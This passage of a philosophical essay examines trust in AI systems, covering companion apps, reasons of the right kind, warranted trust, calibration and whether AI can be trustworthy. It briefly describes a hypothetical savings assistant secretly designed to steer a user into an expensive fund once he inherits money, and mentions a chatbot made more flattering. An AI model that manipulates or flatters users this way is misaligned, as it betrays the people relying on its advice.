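Weijers and Munn would judge the app more favourably. They argue that real friendship between people and AI is already possible, because friendship requires only positive intentions on both sides and mostly rewarding interactions, not feelings. In their example, Shelly and Sam wish their friend Charlie equally well. Shelly, the more emotional of the two, feels greater joy at Charlie's success, but this does not make her a better friend. Weijers and Munn conclude that caring intentions and behaviour are what matter, and that feelings are only a sign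 of them.

They seem right that friends can differ in how much they feel. But Sam still wants Charlie to do well, whereas we have supposed that Nadia's app wants nothing for her. The app therefore fails their test, as Paul does. In a later article, *Human–AI friendship is possible and can be good*, Munn and Weijers (2025) say that these friendships can be good partly because they give people the experience of emotional support. That experience is worth having, but it is an effect of Nadia's trust, and Helen had it too.

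Farzulla (2025) does not require good intentions either. On this account, friendship consists in patterns of interaction and their effects on those involved, regardless of the mental states behind them. A system can be a genuine friend without being conscious if it is consistently engaged, accepting and intellectually stimulating, and supports trust and growth. This is the most direct defence of Nadia's trust, because it makes her friendship with the app real even if nothing in the app cares. But it also seems to make Paul a real friend to Helen, because he differed from Martin only in the mental states that Farzulla sets aside. This account leaves out anything Ruth had that Helen lacked.

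Nadia is better off than Helen in one respect, because the app does not despise her. But her trust may have even less value in itself than Helen's. If Marc Cohen is right, Helen's trust at least showed respect to Paul as an agent who could be motivated by commitments. If the app is not such an agent, Nadia's trust does not show respect to anyone.

If she knows all this, the app is not deceiving her, and the relationship passes Baier's test because it does not depend on her ignorance. But then she no longer trusts the app to care about her. She counts on it for a kind reply in the evening, much as other people count on a favourite radio programme. That is reasonable to want, and its value lies in the comfort it brings her.

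A user who trusts an artificial agent also depends on the company that runs it. In February 2023 Luka, which makes the companion app Replika, removed sexually explicit role-play. Lange reports that users came back to companions they had talked to for months or years and found them "cold" and "distant". In April 2025 OpenAI made ChatGPT more flattering and withdrew the change within days. Users could not prevent or reverse either change from inside the conversation. *We Need a New Ethics for a World of AI Agents* (2025) adds that the developer is always a third party to these relationships and may have aims that conflict with the user's.

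Lange argues that commitment and reconciliation between two parties make sense only if three conditions hold. What each party contributes must be their own, no outsider may be able to change how either party behaves, and no outsider may be able to replace one of them while the relationship continues. Companion apps meet none of these conditions, so Lange thinks it is wrong, other things being equal, to design them to invite the trust and commitment of a personal relationship. He makes no claim about what an AI system is like inside, so his objection would still apply if Nadia's app did care about her.

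Lange's conditions may be too strict for that last case. If a surgeon had secretly been able to rewrite Martin's personality by remote control but never did, Ruth's friendship with him would have been less secure than she thought. Martin would still have cared about her for thirty years, though, and her trust would still have been part of a real friendship. Lange could answer that nobody designed Martin's devotion, whereas a company designs the warmth of its app. That difference is real, but people don't choose the upbringing that makes them warm either. Lange accepts that a sufficiently independent system could meet his conditions. A company's power over a companion is a strong reason not to count on it for years, but if the companion really cared about Nadia, her trust could be valuable for as long as the company left the companion alone.

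## Which reasons make trust right?

A patient may say she trusts her doctor because he has never misled her, because the next surgery is fifty miles away, or because he would be hurt if she doubted him. According to a reasons-based account of trust, whether trust is right depends on the reasons for it, and the aim is to identify which reasons count. Some things that make trust pleasant or useful may not be among them. For example, Nadia slept better because she trusted her companion app, but that is no sign that the app will keep her information private.

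Cohen (2023), in *Trust as an intrinsic good, moral reason to trust*, notes that writers use "reasons to trust" to mean the benefits of trusting, signs that a particular person is trustworthy, or the judgement that a risk is worth taking. Much of the disagreement is about whether the benefits count as reasons to trust.

### Wanting to trust someone

Hieronymi (2008) argues in *The Reasons of Trust* that people trust someone to do something only for reasons that bear on whether he will do it. Philosophers call these reasons of the right kind. If trusting him would be useful, kind or expected, that is a reason of the wrong kind, even if it is a good reason for doing something else.

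Her argument starts from belief. To believe something is to settle the question of whether it is true, and only considerations that bear on that question can settle it. Suppose a millionaire offers a woman £1,000 to believe that it is raining in Lima. She may want to believe it for the money, and may look for some way to make herself do so, but the offer is not evidence about the weather.

Hieronymi holds that trust works in the same way, because fully trusting someone to do something includes believing that he will. She tests this on a drama-class exercise in which a student closes her eyes and falls backwards for the others to catch. Holton had said that a student who is unsure of the others can decide to trust them. In Hieronymi's view, a student who believes that the others will catch her can dismiss any remaining fear as irrational. Another student doubts that they will but falls anyway,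 for the good of the class. Her fear is reasonable, and she can only tell herself that the risk is worth taking. Hieronymi says that this student entrusts herself to the others without fully trusting them.

The difference explains why people mind being trusted only because trusting them might do some good. In another of her examples, a man goes to meet a friend for dinner although he has begun to doubt that she will come. If he tells her this when she arrives, she is more likely to mind that he doubted her than to admire his decision to go anyway.

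People also use "trust" more loosely. If someone hands her savings to a man she thinks is probably a swindler, we might say she has trusted him a lot, meaning she has risked a lot. Hieronymi accepts this use and offers her own as a refinement. Even someone who prefers the looser use can agree that a reason to take a risk on a man need not be a reason to think he will do what he is trusted to do.

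### A hospital that needs its staff to trust

Suppose a hospital buys a system that looks for tumours in chest scans. The managers tell the radiologists that they must trust it, because otherwise it will go unused, the money will be wasted and patients will go on waiting weeks for their results. Suppose all of this is true and convinces a radiologist called Miriam. She then opens a scan in which the system has found nothing but she can see a faint shadow. The managers' reasons don't help her decide whether the shadow is a tumour, because the waiting list would be just as long if the system missed half of all tumours.

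The managers have given Miriam a reason to want to trust the system. They have also given her reasons to act, for instance to ask for its test results or to use it for a month alongside her own readings. She could follow its output on every scan because they told her to, but that would not be trust. Keren's *Trust and Belief* describes a similar case, in which Captain Jones orders his sergeant to act as if he trusts Private Smith. The sergeant obeys and stops checking up on Smith, but he hardly trusts him, because he stopped on the captain's authority and not because of anything he believes about Smith.

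Suppose the managers had said instead that, in a trial on the hospital's own scans, the system missed three tumours in every hundred and the radiologists missed eight. This would be the right kind of reason, because it bears on whether the system is right. It would not settle whether the system is right about the shadow, since Miriam might know of a kind of tumour that the system tends to miss.

The managers' original speech may also contain a little evidence. If Miriam knows that they never buy equipment without testing it, their enthusiasm suggests that the system passed. In that case the testing supports her trust, and the cost of leaving the system idle still gives her no further reason to trust it.

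A person could try to talk herself into trusting an AI by reading only about its successes. Hieronymi points out that beliefs acquired this way are unstable, because a rational person will give up a belief once she realises that what caused it had nothing to do with its truth.

Keren thinks it can still be rational, all things considered, to trust without good evidence. He compares this to a cancer patient who can improve his chances by believing, against the evidence, that he will survive. The patient's belief is unjustified, but he may be wise to acquire it. This is plausible, but it does not help the hospital's managers much, because the patient is risking his own life and Miriam would be risking other people's. The managers would want her to go by how often the system is right.

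### Following the evidence

Simpson's main thesis is that trust should normally follow the evidence that the other person is trustworthy. He argues from the value of trust. We have reason to bring about what is valuable, so our reasons for trusting depend on what makes trust valuable in a given case. We often value trust for what it gets done, and then it is worth having only if the other person does what we trust them to do. Anyone who wants these benefits therefore has a reason to trust well rather than a reason simply to trust.

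We can make a mistake by trusting the wrong people or by failing to trust the right ones. We discover the first mistake when they let us down. The second makes us lose opportunities, often without noticing, and Simpson thinks these losses may be just as large in the long run. Warnings about AI tend to focus on the first mistake, but if the system really does find more tumours than the radiologists, Miriam will harm some of her patients by ignoring it.

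Trust is also valuable as a sign of respect and as part of friendship, and these seem to be reasons to trust people whatever the evidence. Simpson replies that people do not always get something valuable by aiming at it. Someone who takes up cooking to be happy may be disappointed, while someone who wants to become a good cook may find that it makes her happy. He thinks respect is similar. *On the normality of trust* (Pozzi, 2024), a review of his book, explains that a person who trusts on the evidence shows that she thinks the other person is competent and willing to keep a commitment. Most people would prefer that to being trusted out of politeness.

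Simpson allows exceptions, mainly when people are trying to repair trust after a betrayal. He also does not expect people to investigate every stranger. He thinks it is rational to start by trusting where people generally keep their word and others expect them to, and to stop if something counts against it. Pozzi objects that he pays too little attention to people who, because of deep inequalities, cannot assume that others will keep their commitments to them. His thesis can allow for this, since such people have different evidence, but it then follows that starting from trust is rational for some people and not for others in the same society.

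It is also doubtful that this starting point applies to AI systems. A plumber who promises to come on Tuesday faces complaints, a damaged reputation and perhaps a guilty conscience if he doesn't show up. A chatbot can give an assurance in the same words without facing any of these pressures. Users therefore need some other reason to believe it, such as a record of accurate answers.

### Does calculation drive out trust?

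Cohen gives evidence a smaller role. He thinks we always have a moral reason to trust other people, because trusting them shows respect, and that evidence only sets limits on this. For example, a driver need not trust a mechanic with her brakes if he overcharged her last time.

Cohen also thinks that trusting people includes them in a moral community and that distrust can exclude them from it. Following the philosopher Jason D'Cruz, he takes an example from Barack Obama's memoir. When Obama was young, an older woman in his grandparents' building became agitated because he got into the lift behind her, and she ran to tell the manager he was following her. She refused to apologise even after learning he lived there.

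The example shows how much harm distrust can do, but Simpson could also condemn the woman's behaviour, since she had no good evidence against Obama. He and Cohen disagree more clearly when there is little evidence either way. Cohen's moral reason might then be enough to justify trusting a stranger, but it could not justify trusting Miriam's system, because she slights nobody by doubting it. Unless there is someone in an AI system to respect, the case for going by the evidence is stronger for AI than for people.

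A more radical objection is that trust based on evidence is not really trust. Simpson takes it from Becker's *Trust as Noncognitive Security about Motives* (1996). Becker describes trust as a readiness to believe and rely on people, together with a sense of security about their motives. But someone who goes strictly by the evidence will believe and rely on people exactly as far as the evidence supports. Any further readiness would be useless to her and might lead her astray. Becker concludes that accounts which base trust on evidence "appear to eliminate what they say they describe".

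Hieronymi has a related worry, although she thinks trust involves belief. Suppose a woman's colleagues accuse her of a serious mistake, and she tells a friend that she did not make it. If the friend believes her because he has worked out how often she tells the truth, he believes what she says without trusting her, as he would believe a good thermometer.

The economist Oliver Williamson accepted this kind of conclusion. He thought that trust, if it exists at all, belongs among family, friends and lovers, and that people calculate in their other dealings. Becker instead described trust as a disposition that does not depend on what we believe about the other person. This keeps trust separate from calculation, but it leaves people badly exposed to impostors like Alemi, because a patient's sense of security would not depend on her beliefs about her doctor.

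Keren offers a better answer. He agrees that to trust someone we must believe she is trustworthy, and that evidence can support this belief. But he thinks that trusting her also means treating her trustworthiness as a reason not to take precautions. He borrows this idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz's work on authority. An order to hold a bridge gives a soldier a reason to hold it and a reason not to act on his own opinion about whether it is worth holding. Raz calls this second reason pre-emptive because it is a reason to set other reasons aside.

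In Keren's example, a shop owner goes out and leaves an employee alone with the money in the till. If she turns on the security camera to watch him, she does not really trust him, even if she believes he is honest. If she turns it on to make a recording for training new staff, he has nothing to complain about. If she is so nervous about him that she forgets to turn it on, she still does not trust him. She trusts him only if she sees his honesty as a reason not to guard against theft.

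This explains how trust can rest on evidence without being calculation. The owner concludes from the evidence that her employee is honest, and because she trusts him, she stops looking for signs that he is not. According to Pozzi, Simpson answers the objection similarly: people can trust while relying on evidence they already have, but searching for more may undermine their trust.

We also need to know when it is sensible to stop weighing the evidence. Keren says that when we take someone's word for something, our belief depends less on our own evidence and more on theirs. This is sensible if that person is honest and knows more than we do. It fails for two doctors in his paper, Tim and Tom, who each believe a diagnosis only because the other believes it. Once they find this out, neither has any reason to believe it. Two doctors who had each examined the patient before comparing notes would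 not have this problem.

A hospital could make a similar mistake with software. If Miriam clears a scan because the system found nothing, and her managers then treat her agreement as evidence that the system works, they are counting the system's result twice.

People who trust in the way Keren describes are also slow to notice when their trust is misplaced. He imagines a parent who hears that Johnny has been crying but says they can trust the babysitter and should just watch the show. That is sensible if the babysitter is good, but if she isn't, the parents' trust will keep them from finding out. The hospital can guard against this by asking someone other than Miriam to check samples of the system's work. Such checks might hurt a colleague's feelings, but the hospital doesn't need to worry about that with the system.

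### When trust makes people trustworthy

Trusting someone can help make them trustworthy, as McGeer argues of hopeful trust. Philosophers call this trust-responsiveness. In 1995 Philip Pettit explained it by people's desire to be well thought of. Openly relying on someone shows a good opinion of them, which gives them a reason not to disappoint the truster.

Trust-responsiveness, the tendency to do what one is trusted to do because one is trusted, complicates the distinction between right and wrong kinds of reason. "It would do him good if I trusted him" is a reason to want to trust him, but "he will do it if I trust him" can support trust itself because it is evidence about whether he will do it. *Can Trust Itself Ground a Reason to Believe the Trusted?* (2012) similarly argues that the reason to believe a speaker comes from her reliability, not from the trust that may have helped make her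 reliable.

Checking whether a person is trustworthy can also make her less trustworthy. Keren notes that she may become less willing to respond to someone's reliance on her once she sees that he has doubted her, even if he finds strong evidence that she was trustworthy all along.

Like a car, Miriam's system does not respond to trust, and her trust may even make the results worse, since she will catch fewer of its mistakes. To be trust-responsive, a system would have to detect that someone was relying on it for a task and do that task more carefully. Suppose a user tells a chatbot that he will act on its answer without checking it. The right response might be to recheck the calculation or to admit that the answer is uncertain. If the chatbot only sounds more reassuring, the user would have been better off not telling it.

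Researchers could test whether a system responds to being relied on by asking it the same questions with and without signs that someone was relying on the answers, then comparing accuracy. But the system might do better only because engineers programmed it to run extra checks whenever a user mentions that a lot is at stake. Simpson's thesis would let users take those checks into account, because they make the answers more reliable. Hieronymi tentatively suggests a stricter standard, that to trust someone is to rely on her own reasons for acting, especially the reason she has because we are counting on her. On that account, if the system has no reasons of its own, the extra checks let users rely on it more, as they would on a better thermometer, but not trust it.

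Pettit's explanation would also require the system to care what its users think of it, as the people who run the company usually do.

### Reasonable trust in an imitation

Trust can be justified and still misplaced, as the hospitals' trust in Alemi was. Philosophers draw a similar distinction for actions, between what someone ought to do given their evidence (the evidence-relative "ought") and what they ought to do given the facts (the fact-relative "ought"). If a nurse gives a patient a pill from a correctly labelled bottle, not knowing that a factory mistake had made the pill poisonous, she does what she ought to do in the first sense but not in the second.

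Both kinds of reason, a person's evidence and the facts, apply to trust in a machine. Suppose two companies sell AI assistants that advise people on their savings. Sofia's assistant recommends whatever suits her best. Daniel's gives equally good advice, but its maker designed it to push him into an expensive fund if he ever inherits a large sum. Until then the two assistants behave identically, and no test available to a customer could tell them apart. Sofia and Daniel have both had years of good advice and read the same favourable reviews. If it is reasonable for Sofia to trust her assistant, it is reasonable for Daniel to trust his. But the facts do not support his trust, even before he inherits anything.

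Daniel's trust is wrong, though it may seem harsh to say so when he has only been unlucky. Suppose he asks a friend who works for the company whether he should trust the assistant. She ought to tell him not to, even though his evidence is excellent. When people ask whether they should trust something, they want to know whether it is trustworthy, and they look at the evidence because they usually have no other way to find out.

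Daniel could not have followed the rule that trust should depend on trustworthiness itself, because he had only signs of trustworthiness to go on. He used those signs as well as anyone could, and nobody should blame him. But trustworthiness is still the standard for whether his trust was right, which is why he needed evidence in the first place. If it were enough for the assistant to seem trustworthy, his friend would have nothing to warn him about.

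Even the evidence-relative "ought" requires more than a good impression. Suppose Daniel had read that a regulator had fined the company for misleading customers, but had kept trusting the assistant because it was friendly. His trust would have been wrong on the evidence as well as on the facts. Companies can make software friendly whether or not it gives good advice, so the assistant's friendliness should not have counted for much.

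The people who designed Daniel's assistant know about the fund, so they cannot say, as he can, that the evidence available to them made his trust look right.

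## How does trust that follows trustworthiness differ from a lucky match?

Sofia and Daniel had the same evidence about two different assistants. Two people can also use the same system and trust it equally, but one of them is right about it only by luck.

Suppose Anna and George run neighbouring farms. Each summer morning they decide whether to cut hay, which spoils if it gets rained on before it dries. Both use a talking forecast system that is right about the next day's weather 90% of the time, and both are 90% confident in its forecasts. Anna has kept a record, in which the system was right on 45 of the last 50 days. George keeps no record. He likes the system's calm voice, and he would be 90% confident in any forecast given in a calm voice.

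Suppose the company then replaces the system with a cheaper one that has the same voice but is right only 60% of the time. Over the next 20 days, Anna will probably get about 12 correct forecasts instead of 18, and she lowers her confidence as the mistakes add up. George doesn't notice and still expects five wrong forecasts over 50 days, when he will get about 20.

| | Confidence in the 90% system | Confidence some weeks after the swap to the 60% system |
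|---|---|---|
| Anna | 90% | About 60% |
| George | 90% | 90% |

Anna's trust changes some time after the system's accuracy does. A system that is right 60% of the time still has about a 5% chance of getting at least 16 of 20 forecasts right, so she might need more than 20 days to notice a change. She can notice it only because she sees each day whether it rained.

### Trust in a contract

*Formalizing Trust in Artificial Intelligence*, by the computer scientists Jacovi, Marasović and colleagues (2021), offers a definition that distinguishes Anna from George. They start with risk, and say that a person trusts a system only if she thinks it could fail in a way that matters to her.

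They use the word "contract" for what a user trusts an AI system to do, adapting Hawley's idea that trust involves a commitment. A contract can be explicit or implied, and it can cover anything useful, such as giving correct answers, keeping data private or treating people of different races equally. A system may keep one contract and break another, so they think anyone discussing trust in an AI system should specify the contract.

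Even a contract to be correct needs spelling out. Their example is a model that is right only half the time, but it could still be more useful than a coin toss because its mistakes may follow a pattern. Suppose a lender's model is right about 95% of applicants with long credit histories and 5% of those with short ones, and the two groups are the same size. It is right half the time overall, but a loan officer who knew the pattern could follow its recommendations for the first group and do the opposite for the second.

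Under this definition, a system is trustworthy to a contract if it can keep that contract. A person trusts the system to keep the contract if she believes it can and accepts being vulnerable to what it does. Her trust is warranted if the system's trustworthiness causes it, which we can test by asking whether her trust would change if someone changed what the system can do. George's trust was well placed before the swap, because the system was good, but it was never warranted.

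Luck like George's can be quite common. Jacovi and colleagues point out that a well-funded company tends to build both better models and more attractive interfaces, so the two often occur together although neither causes the other. Someone who judges a model by its interface will therefore often be right. But they would trust the model just as much if an engineer damaged it and left the interface alone.

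They define warranted distrust in the same way, as distrust caused by a system's inability to keep a contract. They think developers should want users to have this distrust, because an imperfect system is still useful to people who know where it fails.

The definition also suggests an experiment in which researchers measure how much people trust a system, make the system better or worse, and measure trust again. The size of the change in trust indicates how far the trust was warranted. A single survey cannot show this, since Anna and George would have given the same answer.

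### How capability can affect trust

A system's capability can affect someone's trust only if she has some contact with that capability. Jacovi and colleagues describe two kinds of contact. In the first, trust has an intrinsic cause: the user understands how the system actually reaches its answers, and this fits her idea of good reasoning. They compare this to trusting a doctor because he cites respectable studies. A user might also be reassured to learn that a system that judges essays ignores the number of commas. Understanding alone is not enough, because a patient may easily follow a small decision tree, which reaches its answer through a few yes-or-no questions, without knowing which questions a good diagnosis depends on.

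Trust has an extrinsic cause when it comes from how the system behaves, as Anna's does. The evidence can be an expert's opinion, the system's record in use, or its results on a test set, which is a collection of cases with known answers. Jacovi and colleagues regard this as trust in the evaluation. The evaluation is good only if a system must be able to keep the contract in order to pass. Anna may therefore learn little about November forecasts from her 50 summer days.

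They exclude trust in a system that comes from trusting the company that made it. They classify this as trust between people and say that whether it is warranted is ill-defined. This is a large gap, and it is hard to reconcile with their acceptance of expert opinion, which also works only if the user trusts a person. The swap test seems to apply well enough in both cases, since we can ask whether the expert or the company would have said something different if the system had been worse.

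### Calibration and its limits

Long before chatbots, engineers were studying people who trusted machines too much or too little. *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004) describes the cruise ship Royal Majesty, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground. Some paper mill operators made the opposite mistake and rejected automatic controllers that would have helped them.

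Lee and See define calibration as the correspondence between a person's trust in automation and what the automation can do. Anna and George were both perfectly calibrated before the swap, so we cannot tell them apart by their calibration at a single moment. The same article's concept of resolution is more useful here. Resolution is how precisely a person's trust distinguishes between levels of capability, so it is poor when large differences in capability make only small differences to trust. George's resolution is as poor as it could be, because his confidence did not change when the system lost 30 percentage points of accuracy.

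Resolution still describes a pattern without explaining its cause. If George had only ever used a good system with a calm voice and a bad one with a shrill voice, his trust would have been high for the first and low for the second. His resolution would have looked excellent until he used a bad system that a company had given a calm voice.

Jacovi and colleagues say that people sometimes call warranted trust "calibrated", as though the two were the same. Mehrotra, Degachi and colleagues (2023) distinguish the two in *A Systematic Review on Fostering Appropriate Trust in Human-AI Interaction*, which reviews 65 papers and finds many competing definitions of appropriate trust. They define trust as appropriate when a person believes a system is exactly as trustworthy as it is. They add that "not all appropriate trust needs to be warranted", and give the example of a shopper who trusts a website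 because it looks good, without much evidence about its products.

The shopper's trust is appropriate only if the shop happens to be as good as it looks, and Mehrotra and colleagues do not say that it is. George's trust before the swap is a clearer example of a lucky match. While the match lasted, his trust did him no harm and saved him the trouble of keeping a record. But he had no protection if the system changed, and anyone could have sold him a bad forecast just by getting the voice right.

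Wischnewski, Krämer and Müller (2023), in *Measuring and Understanding Trust Calibrations for Automated Systems*, similarly distinguish between ways of adjusting people's trust. Telling users what a system can and cannot do should produce warranted trust. Giving the system a better reputation or a more human appearance may also raise their trust, but it does not make the system more reliable.

### Problems for the causal definition

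Taken literally, the swap test is too easy to pass, because it requires only that some change in the system's capability could change the user's trust. Even George would stop trusting a system that forecast snow every day in July, so by this standard his trust was warranted. The test needs to specify which changes matter, and in George's case they should include a drop from 90% to 60%.

The same point applies to Sofia. She would notice if her assistant's everyday advice became bad. But if the company secretly gave it the same flaw as Daniel's, she would notice nothing unless she inherited a large sum. Talking about separate contracts lets us say that her trust in its everyday advice is warranted but her trust in what it would do with an inheritance is not.

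Another problem is that a system's capability can affect trust through an irrelevant feature. Suppose a third farmer, Rosa, believes that slow answers are careful ones. The better forecast system happens to take ten seconds longer to reply, so replacing it with the worse one would lower her trust. She passes the test, but only because of the delay, which a company could easily add to a bad system.

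We can detect this with the reverse test, in which researchers keep the system's capability the same and change only the pause or the voice. If trust changes, as it does for both Rosa and George, something other than trustworthiness is affecting it.

Anna passes this test. A false record would mislead her, but she compares each forecast with the weather on her own farm, so the company could give her one only by making the forecasts come true. A system whose forecasts keep coming true is a good one. Her evidence would be much harder to produce with a bad system than Rosa's.

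Trust can also respond to capability and still be far too high. Someone who is 99% confident in the 90% system and 95% confident in the 60% system has responded to the change, but she badly overestimates the worse system. The definition also doesn't specify which way trust should move. If a better system reports uncertainty more often and a user trusts it less for that reason, the change in capability has moved her trust in the wrong direction.

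In their survey of 96 studies, Wischnewski and colleagues report that users can generally tell more reliable systems from less reliable ones, but in some studies users trusted unreliable systems too much and reliable ones too little. In one experiment, people who saw a system's reliability fall from perfect to 80% judged it less reliable than a system that had been at 80% throughout. Their trust fell because the system had got worse, so it passes the causal test, but it fell too far. So trust that has the right cause must also be calibrated.

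### Judging the method

*Justifying Our Credences in the Trustworthiness of AI Systems* (Ferrario, 2024) proposes judging how a user forms her opinion of a system's trustworthiness. It borrows from reliabilism, the theory that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually gets things right.

Ferrario's account concerns credences, which are degrees of confidence between 0 and 1. Suppose a company installs 100 copies of a diagnostic system in different hospitals, and a year later each copy has an 80% chance of still being trustworthy, meaning that it meets the standard its designers set. If a doctor's credence that her copy is trustworthy is 0.8, Ferrario calls it vindicated, because it equals the objective probability. But she might have guessed, and her credence is justified only if it comes from a process that usually produces credences within a tolerated error of the objective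 probability.

Suppose four calm-voiced systems have probabilities of being trustworthy of 0.9, 0.6, 0.3 and 0.2. George gives each a credence of 0.9, while Anna studies their service records and gives them 0.85, 0.65, 0.35 and 0.2. If we tolerate an error of 0.1, Anna's method succeeds for all four systems and George's for one. George's credence in the first system is therefore vindicated, because it matches the probability, but not justified, because his method is unreliable. Ferrario also suggests scoring each credence as 1 minus its distance from the probability and averaging the scores, which gives George 0.6 and Anna about 0.96. His full measure then divides the average by 1 + ε.

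This excludes people whose trust responds to capability but is far too high, since their credences will usually be wrong. Rosa's trust is harder to exclude. If better systems do tend to be slower, judging them by their pauses is a fairly reliable method, at least until companies learn to exploit it.

Whether a method counts as reliable also depends on which cases we include. Buijsman raises this problem for machine-learning systems' answers, and it also affects users' judgements of those systems. If only good companies sold talking forecast systems in George's county, his method would be reliable there and unreliable in the rest of the country.

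Even if the General Medical Council checked every applicant as loosely as it checked Alemi, a reliabilist who counted only correct results would have to call its method excellent, because nearly all the applicants were honest. The method fails the swap test, though, because an applicant with a forged degree got the same answer as one with a real degree.

A good method therefore has to work on bad systems as well as good ones. One of the experiments Ferrario recommends could test this. Researchers would give people versions of a system that stay stable, get worse slowly or get worse quickly, and see whether people's judgements keep up with the changes.

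### How much checking is enough?

Anna's record-keeping takes time, and doctors have less time to spare than farmers do in the evening. A later article, *Being Pragmatic About Reliance and Trust in Artificial Intelligence* (Ferrario, 2025), starts from reliance and argues that people should expect it to be appropriate, efficient and calibrated.

His example is Bob, a lung specialist who uses an AI system to look for COVID-19 on X-rays. Bob's reliance is appropriate if he follows the system when it is right and his own judgement when it is wrong. This is harder than following a good system, because a doctor who accepts every answer from a system that is right 90 times in 100 will be right 90 times but will miss all ten mistakes. Raees and Papangelis (2026) make this point in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, a review of 22 studies, and add that measuring how much people trust a system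 does not show whether they can tell its good advice from its bad.

Bob can tell, but only with a great deal of effort. He reads the system's documentation, interrupts colleagues for second opinions and has an engineer build him a special interface. His colleagues rely on the system just as appropriately with far less effort. Ferrario calls their reliance more efficient and says that they trust the system more. On this account, every case of reliance involves some degree of trust, which increases when people monitor the system less or become more confident that it will succeed. Confidence has to count as well because a hospital's rules may force Bob to keep checking after his doubts are gone.

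Ferrario traces this idea to Mariarosaria Taddeo, who wrote in 2010 about artificial agents dealing with one another. She treated trust as a property of their dealings that reduces the effort an agent needs to reach its goal. In 2023 Michele Loi, Ferrario and Eleonora Viganò extended the idea to all reliance and expressed it mathematically, so that trust falls as monitoring increases and rises with the expected gain from relying. In *How Explainability Contributes to Trust in AI* (2022), Ferrario and Loi call this approach "trust as anti-monitoring".

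An advantage of this account is that researchers can measure monitoring without deciding whether a machine has good will. But it leaves out much of what earlier philosophers meant by trust and, like Nguyen's account, counts Kant's neighbours as trusting him. It also has trouble with a doctor who checks less at the end of a night shift because she is exhausted. Her trust would seem to have risen, although her opinion of the system is the same. Keren's account handles this case better, because checking less shows trust only if she does it because she thinks the system trustworthy.

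The role of expected gain is also doubtful. It makes sense as a measure of how much someone is prepared to leave unguarded, since leaving £10,000 with a stranger shows more trust than leaving £10. But a bigger gain does not make anyone more likely to keep their word. Miriam's managers made a similar mistake when they offered the length of the waiting list as a reason to trust their system. Ferrario accepts that parts of the mathematical model need more work and that nobody has yet tested it systematically.

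While George had the better system, he would score very well on the first two of Ferrario's expectations, because he usually acted on correct forecasts and spent no time checking. Only the calibration requirement counts against him. Ferrario uses "calibration" more strictly than Lee and See, to mean that a correct assessment of what the system can do must cause the reliance. Jacovi and colleagues set a similar condition for trust.

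### Misplaced trust and distrust in medicine

A doctor who trusts a medical AI system can be wrong about whether it is trustworthy, or she can happen to be right but have bad reasons. The same is true of a doctor who distrusts it. This gives eight cases, which we can illustrate with Miriam and the system that reads chest scans.

| Miriam's attitude | Because of some evidence | For an irrelevant reason |
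|---|---|---|
| Trusts a good system | It did well in a large trial on the hospital's own scans | It is the quickest one to open |
| Trusts a bad system | It found a tumour last week that everyone else had missed | The salesman was persuasive |
| Distrusts a good system | It gave an absurd answer yesterday | She dislikes the founder's religion |
| Distrusts a bad system | Its makers used only scans of adults, and her patients are children | She dislikes all new software |

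Miriam's attitude is as it should be in only two of the eight cases, where she trusts the good system because of the trial and where she distrusts the bad one because of the missing children's scans. In the two other cases where she has some evidence, she makes too much of it. A bad system will sometimes find a difficult tumour, and one such success is little evidence of how it will do on the next thousand scans. She was right to reject yesterday's absurd answer, but if she stops using a good system because of it, her later patients will lose the benefit.

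The mistakes also harm different people. If Miriam trusts the bad system, her patients may go untreated. If she distrusts the good one, they may miss an early diagnosis, and if her reason is prejudice, she also insults the founder.

A doctor who trusts a good diagnostic system because it opens quickly harms nobody at first. Her patients get the same diagnoses as they would if she had read the system's trial and trusted it for that reason. The hospital might not discover that her trust depends on speed until it buys a worse system that opens just as fast and she trusts that one too.

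## What would make an AI system trustworthy?

Anna wants only correct forecasts from her forecast system, so it is fairly clear what would make it trustworthy. People want more than correct answers from a doctor or a financial adviser. Some philosophers think that no current AI system can provide the rest, however accurate it is, and that calling one trustworthy is therefore a category mistake.

### The case that nothing would

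In 2019 a group of experts advising the European Commission published guidelines for "trustworthy AI". The group wanted people to be able to trust the technology as well as the organisations behind it. *In AI We Trust* (Ryan, 2020) accepts trust in the organisations but denies that anyone can properly trust the technology.

Ryan considers three accounts of trust. In all of them, when A trusts B to do X, A is confident that B will do it, thinks B is competent to do it, and is vulnerable if B does not. A passenger can be in this position with a self-driving car. The account Ryan calls rational requires nothing else. The affective account, which he takes from Baier and Jones, also requires B to act out of good will towards A. The normative account requires B to have obligations to A and to deserve blame for breaking them.

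Ryan thinks the rational account describes reliance, not trust. In an example he borrows from the philosopher Nancy Potter, a sexist employer treats the women on his staff properly only because he fears legal penalties. If they know this, they can predict what he will do, but they do not trust him. Ryan argues that AI does not qualify as trustworthy under the other two accounts either. Engineers can make a system act as though it cares about its user, but he argues that it feels nothing, so it cannot be moved by the thought that someone is counting on it. He also argues that it cannot bear responsibility. When a fault in a self-driving car causes a crash, he thinks we should hold the manufacturer responsible, and he fears that calling the car trustworthy would help the manufacturer avoid blame.

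Ryan takes one of his examples from Herman Tavani, who imagines a robot chauffeur called Johnny-Bot. Tavani's wife needs to get to hospital quickly, but the robot will not drive through a red light or let him take the wheel. Tavani says he felt let down, though it would be unfair to accuse the robot of betraying him, since its program left it no choice. Ryan concludes that AI can only disappoint people. But Baier treated feeling let down as a response to broken trust, distinct from mere disappointment, so Tavani's reaction fits her account better than Ryan allows.

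In *Limits of trust in medical AI*, Hatherley (2020) reaches a similar conclusion about medicine. He compares Stan, a burglar who relies on a homeowner to leave for work at nine on Monday, with Brendan, who trusts the doctor who has treated his chronic illness for 15 years. The difference lies in the doctor's motives and obligations, and Hatherley says an AI system has neither. Even Hardin, who asks only that the trusted person treat the truster's interests as her own, wrote that he would not trust a "fully programmed automaton" that served his interests. If a system's wrong diagnosis led to a patient's death, we would blame its designers, the supervising doctor or the hospital. Hatherley compares trusting an AI system to trusting the sun to rise, and prefers the term "reliable AI".

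He also worries that if AI systems become better than doctors at diagnosis, doctors will have to defer to them. Patients will then depend less on a person they can trust and more on a machine they can only rely on, and may lose some of what makes the relationship with a doctor valuable.

That worry would remain whatever words we used, but Ryan and Hatherley may define "trustworthy" too narrowly. A parent can trust a six-year-old to feed the cat, although few people would hold the child responsible if the cat went hungry. A patient who asks whether a diagnostic system is trustworthy usually wants to know whether it would be a mistake to depend on it, not whether it has feelings.

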